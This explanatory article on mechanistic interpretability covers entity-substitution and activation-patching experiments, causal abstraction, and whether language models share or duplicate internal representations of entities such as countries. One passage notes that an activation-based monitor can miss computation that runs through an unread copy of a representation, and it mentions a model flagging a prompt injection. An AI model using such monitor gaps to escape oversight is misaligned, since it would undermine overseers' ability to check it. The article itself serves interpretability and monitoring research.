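# Entity substitution experiments as evidence for shared versus duplicated representations in language models

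## Entities, activations and the substitution experiment

An entity substitution experiment tests how a language model represents the entity it is asked about. Researchers replace the model's internal representation of one entity, such as France, with that of another, such as China, without changing the prompt, and observe which answers change. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining and altering its internal computations.

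In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, unfinished sentences about France, including ones about its capital, its continent and the language most people speak there. They then made the same change inside the model for every sentence, swapping the internal direction that stands for France with the one for China. The model completed the sentences with China's capital, continent and language, although the prompt still said "France".

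The answers alone are not enough to conclude that the model uses one representation of the country for every question, because we can't tell from them what the exchanged vector contained or what else inside the model carried the same information.

### What happens to "The capital of France is"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" typically becomes five tokens. The model then scores every token that might come next, and "Paris" should score highest.

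At each token position, the model maintains a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. At the first layer, the vector at "France" holds little more than the identity of the word. By the last layer, the vector at the final token, "is", holds enough information for the model to compute scores for the next token by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix. These intermediate vectors are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for every prompt. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same across prompts.

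A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at "is", for example, it weighs up the tokens so far and copies in a mixture of what they hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a wide nonlinear step, and it often does the work of retrieving facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Leaving out some normalisation steps, they write a layer as

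$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has written to it. The plus signs matter. The vector at layer 20 is the original word vector plus everything that twenty rounds of attention and MLP have written.

To predict "Paris" at "is", the model must move information there from "France". It could move the country and look up the capital at "is", or look up the capital at "France" and move that.

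The additive structure also explains how researchers can replace an entity without disturbing the rest of the vector. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption, an activation is a sum of vectors, one per concept. Subtracting the vector for France and adding the one for China leaves the other concepts unchanged. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that a plain sum is inadequate because it would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". They model activations as sums of pairs, each binding a content to a role such as subject or object. A substitution then changes the content in one role but not the role itself.

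In these models, attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at a token cannot depend on later words. If a sentence opens with "France", the vector at that word is therefore the same whatever question follows. All the questions share one activation in this trivial sense, but it is harder to determine whether the later computations for capital, language and continent use the same part of it.

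### Activation patching, step by step

Entity substitution uses activation patching, a general procedure that overwrites part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the steps using two landmarks, the Colosseum and the Louvre. The steps below use countries instead.

1. Source run: give the model "The capital of China is" and save its activations.
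2. Target run: give it "The capital of France is", which it would normally complete with "Paris".
3. Site: choose a layer and a token, for instance the residual stream after layer 10 at the country's name.
4. Overwrite: when the target run reaches that site, put the saved "China" vector in place of the "France" vector and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Measure: compare the output with that of the unmodified target run.

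The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum shows where the model represents the language, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows what determines which attribute it recalls. A test of entities therefore needs prompts that differ only in the entity.

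The site of the patch matters just as much. Patching at "France" in a late layer may have no effect, because attention has already carried the relevant information to "is". Patching at "is" in a late layer may well produce "Beijing", but only because it copies over the finished answer, so the result is not evidence of how the model represents the country. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) observed the effect of depth in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, using two-step questions such as naming the head of state of a person's country. Shi inserted the model's own representation of the unstated country into the prompt. Inserting it between layers 2 and 10 helped the model answer, but inserting it in late layers did not. Gurnee and colleagues avoided choosing a single site by exchanging their two directions at every token across a band of middle layers.

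For the last step, Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a site $S$ as

$$M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h})),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, the second term is the output with the vector $\tilde h$ written into $S$, and $M$ is whatever number the experimenter has decided to track. If $M$ is the score for "Paris", a positive result means that the patch cost "Paris" support.

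The crudest choice of $M$ is whether the top answer changed. This is often what we ultimately care about, but it misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. For example, a patch might lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise that of "Beijing" from 0.001 to 0.3. The top answer would still be "Paris", even though the log-probability of "Beijing" (the natural logarithm of its probability) would have risen by 5.7.

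Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Model components add to logits, so equal contributions have equal effects whatever the starting value, whereas adding 2 to a logit can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. But the logit difference can mislead, because a patch that only damages the model lowers "Paris" towards all the other answers and so narrows its gap to "Beijing", even if no information about China was transferred. Researchers who report a successful substitution should therefore check that the new answer rose.

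### Putting in, taking out and reading off

If patching in "China" makes the model output "Beijing", that is evidence that the inserted vector was sufficient to determine the answer in that prompt. Evidence of necessity comes from removing a representation and finding that the model no longer gives the right answer. Experimenters remove a representation by overwriting it with zeros, with an average over many prompts, or with activations from a corrupted prompt. Neither result implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits.

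A researcher who only removes representations, or only patches them back in, will misread one of two kinds of circuit. In the first, the model represents "France" at two sites, A and B, and either is enough to produce the answer "Paris". Removing A changes nothing because B still supplies the country, so A can look irrelevant. Patching A back into a run where both sites are corrupted restores the answer, which shows that A is enough on its own. In the second kind of circuit, the answer needs both sites. Removing A alone breaks the answer, but patching only A back in when both are corrupted has no effect.

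Self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one, further complicates removal in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a model may have used information even if removing it leaves performance unchanged.

Swapping one real country for another removes one entity and inserts a second, so the outcomes are more informative than those of deletion alone. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Beijing", the new vector was sufficient at that site to change it. If "Paris" becomes less likely but "Beijing" does not become more likely, the site mattered but the inserted vector was not sufficient. If "Paris" remains as likely as before, the result is ambiguous, because later computation may not use that site for this question, or another copy of "France" may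 have outweighed the patch.

Even a successful substitution provides limited evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), an audit of the field, found that patching claims rest on several assumptions, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. Testing one site at a time is a further weakness, since a site's effect may depend on activity at other sites. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports experiments that patched pairs of sites in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction between the sites showed up over ten times more strongly, in mean square, when both were patched together than when each was patched alone.

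Reading a representation gives weaker evidence than either kind of intervention. Researchers usually read one with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the prompt from an activation. If a probe can recover "France" from the vector at "is", the information is present there, but later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one example. A powerful probe can also succeed by learning patterns of its own, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and check how much better the first one does.

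*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between probe accuracy and the causal effect of patching in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that cover the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the model's prediction. In the middle layers, patching positions that cover objects flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

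Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use causal inference to explain which claims each kind of experiment supports. A probe supports the claim that a property can be decoded from a layer, while an intervention supports the claim that changing this activation changes the output on the prompts tested. Neither shows that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism, and in the France case that step most needs support.

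### One activation or one stored fact

The question "Does the model have one representation of France?" can be about activations or about weights, and discussions of these experiments often conflate the two.

The question about activations is whether the computations that produce the capital, the language and the continent all use the same internal representation of the country during a run. The question about weights is whether training has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France in one place that the model uses however someone asks for it. The difference is like that between a key and an entry in a database, where "France" is the key and its capital is an entry under that key. Many queries can use the same key even if the entries are in separate tables and the same entry is duplicated in several of them.

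Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied how language models store facts. A well-designed knowledge base has what they call a single source of truth, so an open question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a multiple-choice item about France's capital all draw on the same record. They looked for small sets of neurons and attention heads whose removal damages a fact in one format while largely sparing it in others, and found such sets in all four models they examined. They take this as evidence that the models encode facts separately for different tasks.

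That finding is compatible with a shared activation. The model could read the same vector for France when answering an open question and a multiple-choice item, but pass it through different weights. The France–China swap does not change the weights. With China's direction in place, the model answers "Beijing", but the experiment does not show whether it would use the same weights if the question were asked another way. Gurnee and colleagues changed the relation (capital, language, continent), whereas Elhelo and colleagues held the relation fixed and changed the format. Even a database with no duplicates stores a country's capital and language as separate entries, so only changing the format can reveal duplicate storage of one fact.

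The answers matter for fine-tuning, or further training on new text, which is a common way to give a model a new fact. Shi taught three models facts such as a person's new citizenship, and they repeated the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They were right only about 30 per cent of the time on questions that needed the new fact as an intermediate step, such as who heads the state of that person's country. Inserting the model's own representation of the new country at the right position largely repaired the second step. The training had changed the model's answer to direct questions about the country, but had left the representation used in the next step mostly unchanged.

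Removing a fact runs into the same difficulty. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to forget Tom Cruise's nationality that fails the direct question but can still name the continent his country is in. In the paper's own tests, how thoroughly a fact seemed forgotten varied widely with the form of the question. If each way of asking has its own encoding, an editor has to find them all, and a developer who checks only one format can't be sure the fact is gone in the others. The model can also be inconsistent in ordinary use, naming a capital when asked directly but picking the wrong option in a multiple-choice test.

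People who want to monitor models need to know which representations to read. Gurnee and colleagues read intermediate activations as lists of words that the model is disposed to say. In one example, those words show the model flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack it. A monitor that uses such a readout covers only the computations that depend on the representation it reads. If a task uses a separate copy, the monitor can display "France" while the answer comes from that copy.

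## What a successful substitution does and does not identify

Suppose a researcher replaces a model's whole activation for France with its activation for China, and the answers for capital, language, continent and currency all change. At least five arrangements inside the model would produce this result.

Several structures could produce a successful substitution. In the simplest, the swapped activation contains a shared variable, a single representation of the country that the model uses to answer all four questions (capital, language, continent and currency). It could instead contain per-use copies, with one representation of France for the capital, another for the language and so on. Overwriting the whole activation replaces them all. With backup copies, the representations are interchangeable, and any one of them is enough to answer any of the questions. With downstream copies, the model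 derives further representations from an early one at later layers or tokens, so an early swap changes those too, even if each question uses a different one. Finally, the activation could be an answer bundle, in which case the model has already retrieved Paris, French, Europe and the euro by the layer where the swap happens, and replacing the vector replaces the answers too.

These arrangements can coexist. A model might have one variable for the country at layer 5 and a bundle of answers at the same token by layer 15, so the right description may depend on the layer. The table gives the predictions of each hypothesis assuming that it alone holds.

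| Hypothesis | Swap along a direction fitted on the capital question | Swap one part, clamp the rest | Whole swap at later layers | Replace only "Paris" with "Beijing" at the country's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variable | All answers change | All change or none does, depending on the size of the push | Each answer stops changing once its question has read the country | No answer changes |
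| Per-use copies | Only the capital changes | One answer changes | Answers may stop changing at different layers | No answer changes |
| Backup copies | All change, if the direction moves enough copies | None changes until enough copies move | The swap fails once enough copies lie elsewhere | No answer changes |
| Downstream copies | All change at the source, perhaps only the capital at a later copy | Swapping the source with its copies clamped changes nothing | The swap fails once the copies have formed elsewhere | No answer changes |
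| Answer bundle | Only the capital changes | One answer changes | All change, before and after the model looks up the answers | Only the capital changes |

### A toy model with four readers

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how easily several copies of a variable can look like a single variable.

Call the later computation that answers one kind of question a reader, and suppose there are four, for capital, language, continent and currency. Each uses only its own axis in the country's activation. The axes $u_1$ to $u_4$ are perpendicular and have length 1. France has the value +1 on each axis and China has −1:

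$$h_{\text{France}} = b + u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4, \qquad h_{\text{China}} = b - u_1 - u_2 - u_3 - u_4,$$

where $b$ is everything else in the vector and is perpendicular to all four axes. Reader $q$ computes $u_q \cdot h$, the value on its axis. It gives France's answer if the value is positive and China's if it is negative.

Replacing the whole vector turns the four values from +1 to −1, so all four answers flip. Subtracting the difference of means, the average activation for France minus the average for China, also flips all four in the toy model, although it looks more selective. The copies always vary together across ordinary prompts, so any average difference between the countries contains all of them, in this case $2(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4)$. Subtracting a direction fitted on the capital question alone changes only the capital. The shortest change that flips reader 1 lies along $u_1$, and subtracting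 $2u_1$ leaves the values at −1, 1, 1 and 1.

A second model could have exactly the same activations but one shared variable. All four of its readers would use the same axis, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4)$, on which France has the value +2 and China −2.

| Change to the France vector | Four copies: values on $u_1$ to $u_4$ | Answers that flip | Shared variable: value on $s$ | Answers that flip |
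|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole swap with China | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Subtract $2(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4)$ | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Subtract $2u_1$ | −1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtract $6u_1$ | −5, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The two models have identical activations for both countries, so no probe could distinguish the models. They differ only in the weights that read those activations, and detecting this difference requires an intervention that moves the four axes separately.

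Even in this example, fitting a direction takes some care. A common method takes a direction $r$ of length 1 and replaces France's value along it with China's. With $r = u_1$, this changes the value for reader 1 to −1. With the mixture $r \approx 0.87u_1 + 0.29(u_2+u_3+u_4)$, it changes that value to −2, because France and China also differ along the other three axes, and those differences increase the change along $u_1$. The mixture also changes the other three values to 0, the boundary between the two answers. A search that maximizes only the effect on the capital question therefore finds a direction that nearly flips the other answers too, even though the readers share nothing. Limiting the size of the change avoids this.

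For backup copies, suppose instead that one reader averages three copies of the country, each at +1 for France. Switching one copy to China gives an average of $(−1+1+1)/3 = 1/3$, so the answer is still "Paris". Switching a second copy gives −1/3, and the answer becomes "Beijing". A researcher who tested the copies one at a time, and looked only at the top answer, would conclude that none of them mattered. Even deleting two copies, by setting them to zero, leaves the average at 1/3 and the answer at "Paris". Switching one copy and deleting two both lower the underlying score from 1 to 1/3, but the top answer doesn't show this.

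If three copies of a variable sit in the same vector and every component that reads them uses only their sum, "three backup copies" and "one variable spread over three axes" describe the same thing. The distinction matters when the copies are at different tokens or layers, because the model can then compute or lose them separately.

### Interventions that separate the hypotheses

The most direct test, which follows from the toy model, is to fit a direction on one question and try it on the others. If a direction fitted only on the capital question also changes the model's answers about language and continent, the model is less likely to hold a separate copy of the country for each use. The researcher must fit the direction by intervening on the capital question, because a direction computed from the two countries' average activations will include every copy, whichever question the researcher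 had in mind.

A researcher can also swap one part of the representation and clamp the rest, holding it at its values from the unmodified run. Clamping is particularly useful for testing whether one representation is a downstream copy of another. If swapping an early representation of France for one of China changes the capital the model names, but the change disappears when a later representation is clamped, then the early swap acted through the later representation. But clamping can put the model in a state that no prompt produces, with China in one layer and France in the next. Self-repair can also hide the effect of changing one part.

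Patching at successive depths helps find where copies form. Suppose a swap at the country's token changes all four answers at layer 5, but only the continent answer at layer 12. By layer 12, the information for the other three questions has probably moved to other tokens. This result alone doesn't establish that the model uses different copies for different questions, because it might read the same variable at a different layer for each one.

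To test for an answer bundle, the researcher can swap the answer instead of the entity, replacing the "Paris" direction with the "Beijing" direction at the country's token. Transformers load many of an entity's attributes into its last token in the early and middle layers (entity enrichment), so the capital may well be stored there. If the model's answer about the capital changes but its answer about the language doesn't, the model can use a capital stored at that token. Finding out whether the country swap worked through that stored capital takes a separate test, in which the researcher swaps the country while clamping the "Paris" direction and checks whether the model still answers "Paris".

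Another way to test whether the vector at "France" is just a bundle of answers is to ask a question whose answer the model could not have stored in advance. That vector cannot depend on later words, so a prompt can name the country first and then introduce an arbitrary code, such as red for France and blue for China. If a swap at the country's token alone changes the answer from "red" to "blue", the vector must have carried something that identifies the country. A list of answers would not be enough unless the model inferred France from "Paris".

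Patching a whole activation can distinguish between mechanisms if the prompts are chosen so that each mechanism predicts a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this for questions about lists. In their first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the whole vector at the last token from the second run into the first. If the vector carries Ann's position in the list, which is second, the answer should become "jam", the second item in the first prompt. If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch does nothing, the answer stays "tea".

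But "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that these prompts therefore cannot distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer, and they ran a further experiment to do so. Most country swaps have the same weakness, because "Beijing" is also the answer to the China prompt. Using a different question in each run helps. Suppose a patch at the country's name is taken from a prompt about China's language and inserted into a prompt about France's capital, and the model answers "Beijing". The patch did not simply carry over the finished answer, which was "Chinese", but it could still have carried a bundle of facts about China, including its capital.

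Tasks that do not follow the swap are often more informative than tasks that do. If four answers change and a fifth still depends on France, the model also uses a representation other than the swapped one. Before drawing this conclusion, the researcher has to confirm that the fifth answer depends on the country at all, by changing the country's name in the prompt, and check that the swap was not just too weak for that task.

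The last test compares how often all four answers change together with how often they would if each changed independently. Suppose each answer changes in 80 per cent of trials. If the changes were independent, all four would occur together in $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent, of trials. If one variable determined all four answers, they could change together in up to 80 per cent. A result near 80 per cent would suggest a common cause, but that cause might be the intervention itself rather than a shared variable. A difference-of-means swap moves all the copies together, so it will tend to succeed or fail on all the questions together. Swaps may also fail on every question when the model has learned little about the country. The comparison is more convincing when the direction comes from one question and the trials are matched for country.

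### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version of the claim that a network "has" a variable for the country. It compares two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules for computing them. The low-level model $L$ is the network, and its variables are activations. The high-level model $H$ is a short algorithm. For countries, $H$ could set a variable $E$ to the country named in the prompt and output $Y = \text{lookup}(q, E)$, where $q$ is the question.

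An alignment connects the two. It assigns each high-level variable $X$ its own group of low-level variables, $\Pi_X$, and a function $\pi_X$ that translates the group's values into values of $X$. Low-level variables that belong to no group are ignored. The alignment also fixes a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

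$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$ and "Solve" means running the model to get the values of all its variables. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Researchers usually run interchange interventions to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. These are activation patches whose outcomes the algorithm predicts. For example, researchers patch activations from a prompt about China into the network's run on a prompt about France, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these interventions for which the outputs match.

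Networks tend to spread information over many neurons, so the variable may not correspond to any particular group of neurons. Researchers therefore often rotate the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and rotate back. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

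Four copies can still pass this formal test as one variable. Consider a second algorithm with four variables, $E_1$ to $E_4$, all set to the country in the prompt, and an output $Y = \text{lookup}(q, E_q)$. Geiger and colleagues allow several variables to merge into one whose value is the combination of theirs. The four variables agree on every ordinary prompt, so the only combinations that occur are France in all four, China in all four and so on. The translation has to cover only values that some prompt produces, so it can relabel these combinations "France" and "China". The four-copy algorithm then passes every interchange test for the one-variable algorithm, and at that level of description the model does have one variable. Setting $E_1$ to China and the other three to France would expose the copies, but that combination has no translation, so the test never includes it.

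*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under matched interventions does not establish where each high-level variable is in the low-level model. An alignment specifies the location, but the merged copies show that the location may still contain several parts.

### When several explanations fit

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations could determine its value. Similarly, an explanation in interpretability is identifiable if the experiments rule out every alternative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example where redundancy prevents this. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit with two sufficient sites, deleting either copy (setting it to 0) leaves the output correct. Three explanations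 therefore fit perfectly: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are symmetrical.

Interchange interventions show that the output in this case depends on both $A$ and $B$. When the input is 0, setting $A$ to 1 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only $B$. Setting $B$ to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that uses only $A$. However, when the input is 1, setting $A$ to 0 has no effect, because $B$ is still 1. A researcher who tested only swaps from 1 to 0 would miss both copies, which is a reason to test China to France as well as France to China. This example is unusually easy because its designer knows where the copies are. In a large network, redundant pathways may depend on the context, and finding interventions that separate them is an open problem.

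Researchers have found incompatible explanations even in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network. They also count it as a conflict when one algorithm fits in two different subspaces of a network. This second kind of conflict is more worrying for the country swap, because the algorithm "read the country, then look up the answer" may be right while the claimed location of the country in the network is wrong.

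The problem becomes extreme if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always give different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that it solves the task. The first three are plausible for language models. If every prompt has its own activation, an unrestricted map can give each activation whatever label the algorithm requires. And since each output can be produced by some activation, the map back can always select one that gives the answer the algorithm predicts, so the map may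 be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The proof doesn't imply that researchers can easily learn such maps, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. Flexible non-linear maps nevertheless aligned an algorithm for the task with models of every size, and reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy over the course of training roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

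Methods that only read activations can also find structure in random networks. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond. In the paper's own test, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an earlier language model. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

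A test with place names is closer to the country case. Probes on Pythia-160M's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the places' coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). Probes applied after random layers still explained about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography, but much of what a probe finds at "France" may come from the word itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each result with such randomised controls. For a country swap, a researcher could repeat the procedure with shuffled country labels, or with random directions of the same length, and count how many answers change.

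### Restricted maps and new cases

One response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. Rotations and other linear maps cannot relabel activations arbitrarily, and in the Pythia experiments they failed on the untrained models where non-linear maps succeeded. Much of the work on entities uses even simpler methods, either overwriting a whole activation or subtracting a difference of means. Neither method involves a map trained to produce the desired answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

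Linear maps, however, can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They chose a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia-1B, they found an intervention under which the subject's gender appeared to control the verb's number. The map had used a direction that distinguishes men from women to push the activation along another direction that controls the choice between "is" and "are".

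Their second case was a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent whether the units digits produce a carry. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 plus 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates controlled the answer well. When Sutter and colleagues removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so addition hardly seemed to depend on them. They note that self-repair could also explain the small drop. When they moved activations around the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs, they found that the direction separating carry from no-carry prompts was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and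 plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

A learned country swap could also succeed without finding the representation that the model uses to look up capitals. Many directions separate prompts about France from prompts about China, and others make "Beijing" more likely, so a trained map could simply connect one of each. A related illusion in learned subspaces depends on directions that are inactive in normal use. Parasite features like this don't need such directions, so checking that the steering direction is active on ordinary prompts won't exclude them.

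Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to the 2025 theorem differently. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives the researcher a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. Philosophers have long made similar arguments about physical systems and computer programs. But Geiger and colleagues hold that an implementation explains behaviour only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, if a child can judge whether two shapes or two faces are the same, and we credit the child with a general method for judging sameness, the method should also work for arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect the algorithm to predict the network's behaviour in new cases.

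The Pythia experiments provide some evidence for this standard. When the training and test sentences used different names, the non-linear map that had looked successful had low accuracy on the test set. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. They leave open which maps researchers should allow, and expect the answer to vary with the kind of system and task.

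Testing generalisation is a good way to catch maps that merely fit their training data, but the choice of held-out data matters. Testing on new countries would not reveal the copies in the toy model. If the model also sets all four axes together for Brazil and Japan, a difference-of-means swap will change all four answers, as it would with a shared variable. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the researcher fits the direction on some questions and tests it on others, or moves one part of the activation without the rest.

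## Replacing a whole entity activation during factual recall

The standard account of factual recall would lead us to expect the answer bundle, even though that arrangement may look the most contrived of those that could explain a successful swap. Researchers developed this account between 2022 and 2024, mostly by studying GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are small and old by current standards. According to the account, a model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in four steps.

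1. Attention in the early layers gathers information from the tokens of the name at its last token, so the vector at "Merkel" comes to represent the whole name.
2. MLPs in the early and middle layers load facts about her into that vector, which is the process of entity enrichment.
3. Attention moves the relation, "mother tongue", to the final token, "is".
4. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract "German" from the enriched vector and writes it at the final token.

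### How researchers arrived at this account

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls 1,000 facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. For each fact, they saved every activation from a clean run. They then added random noise to the word vectors of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one activation restored from the clean run. Restoring the vector at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the retrieved facts to the end of the prompt.

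Restoring an activation shows that it is enough to bring back the answer, but does not show when the model uses it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested this by stopping the final token from attending to chosen words for a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words, which state the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final token before information about the subject.

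They also examined what the vector at the name's last token contains. They multiplied it by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for the next token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens grew through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Switching off the MLPs in consecutive early layers cut this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

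In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer wrote a vector at the final token whose top-scoring word was the model's answer. But in the subject's vector, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The subject's vector may hold the answer weakly, among many other facts, or it may mainly identify the subject, with attention retrieving the answer. Geva and colleagues found some support for the second reading: in 30.2 per cent of these cases, the weights of a single attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within an attention layer) already linked the subject's name to the answer.

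### Facts that the question did not ask for

If the vector for France is an answer bundle, it should contain France's language even when the prompt asks for its capital. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed a way to look for such facts. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does between the enriched subject vector $s$ and its final vector by a single linear map:

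$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

The matrix $W$ describes how the final vector responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight examples. The vector $b$ is an offset, and $\beta$ is a constant that corrects for $W$ underestimating the size of the response.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J. For almost half of them, the map gave the same answer as the full model on more than 60 per cent of subjects. It did much worse when applied to the word vectors from before the first layer, so the early layers must add information that the map relies on. Linear methods worked poorly for some relations. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched the model on more than 6 per cent of these cases.

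These maps can also decode facts that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Bill Bradley was a", one map decoded "basketball" from GPT-J's activations and another decoded "Princeton", the university he attended. In another test, each prompt contained a false statement twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, followed by the start of the same statement for GPT-J to complete. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood, but the true answer was among the map's top three outputs for 71 per cent of prompts.

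This is good evidence that the vector contains enough information to recover several facts, whichever question is asked, but weaker evidence that it already stores those facts as separate items. The map approximates the later layers, so it includes any lookup they perform. It could extract "London" from a vector that already encodes London, or it could derive "London" from a vector that only identifies England.

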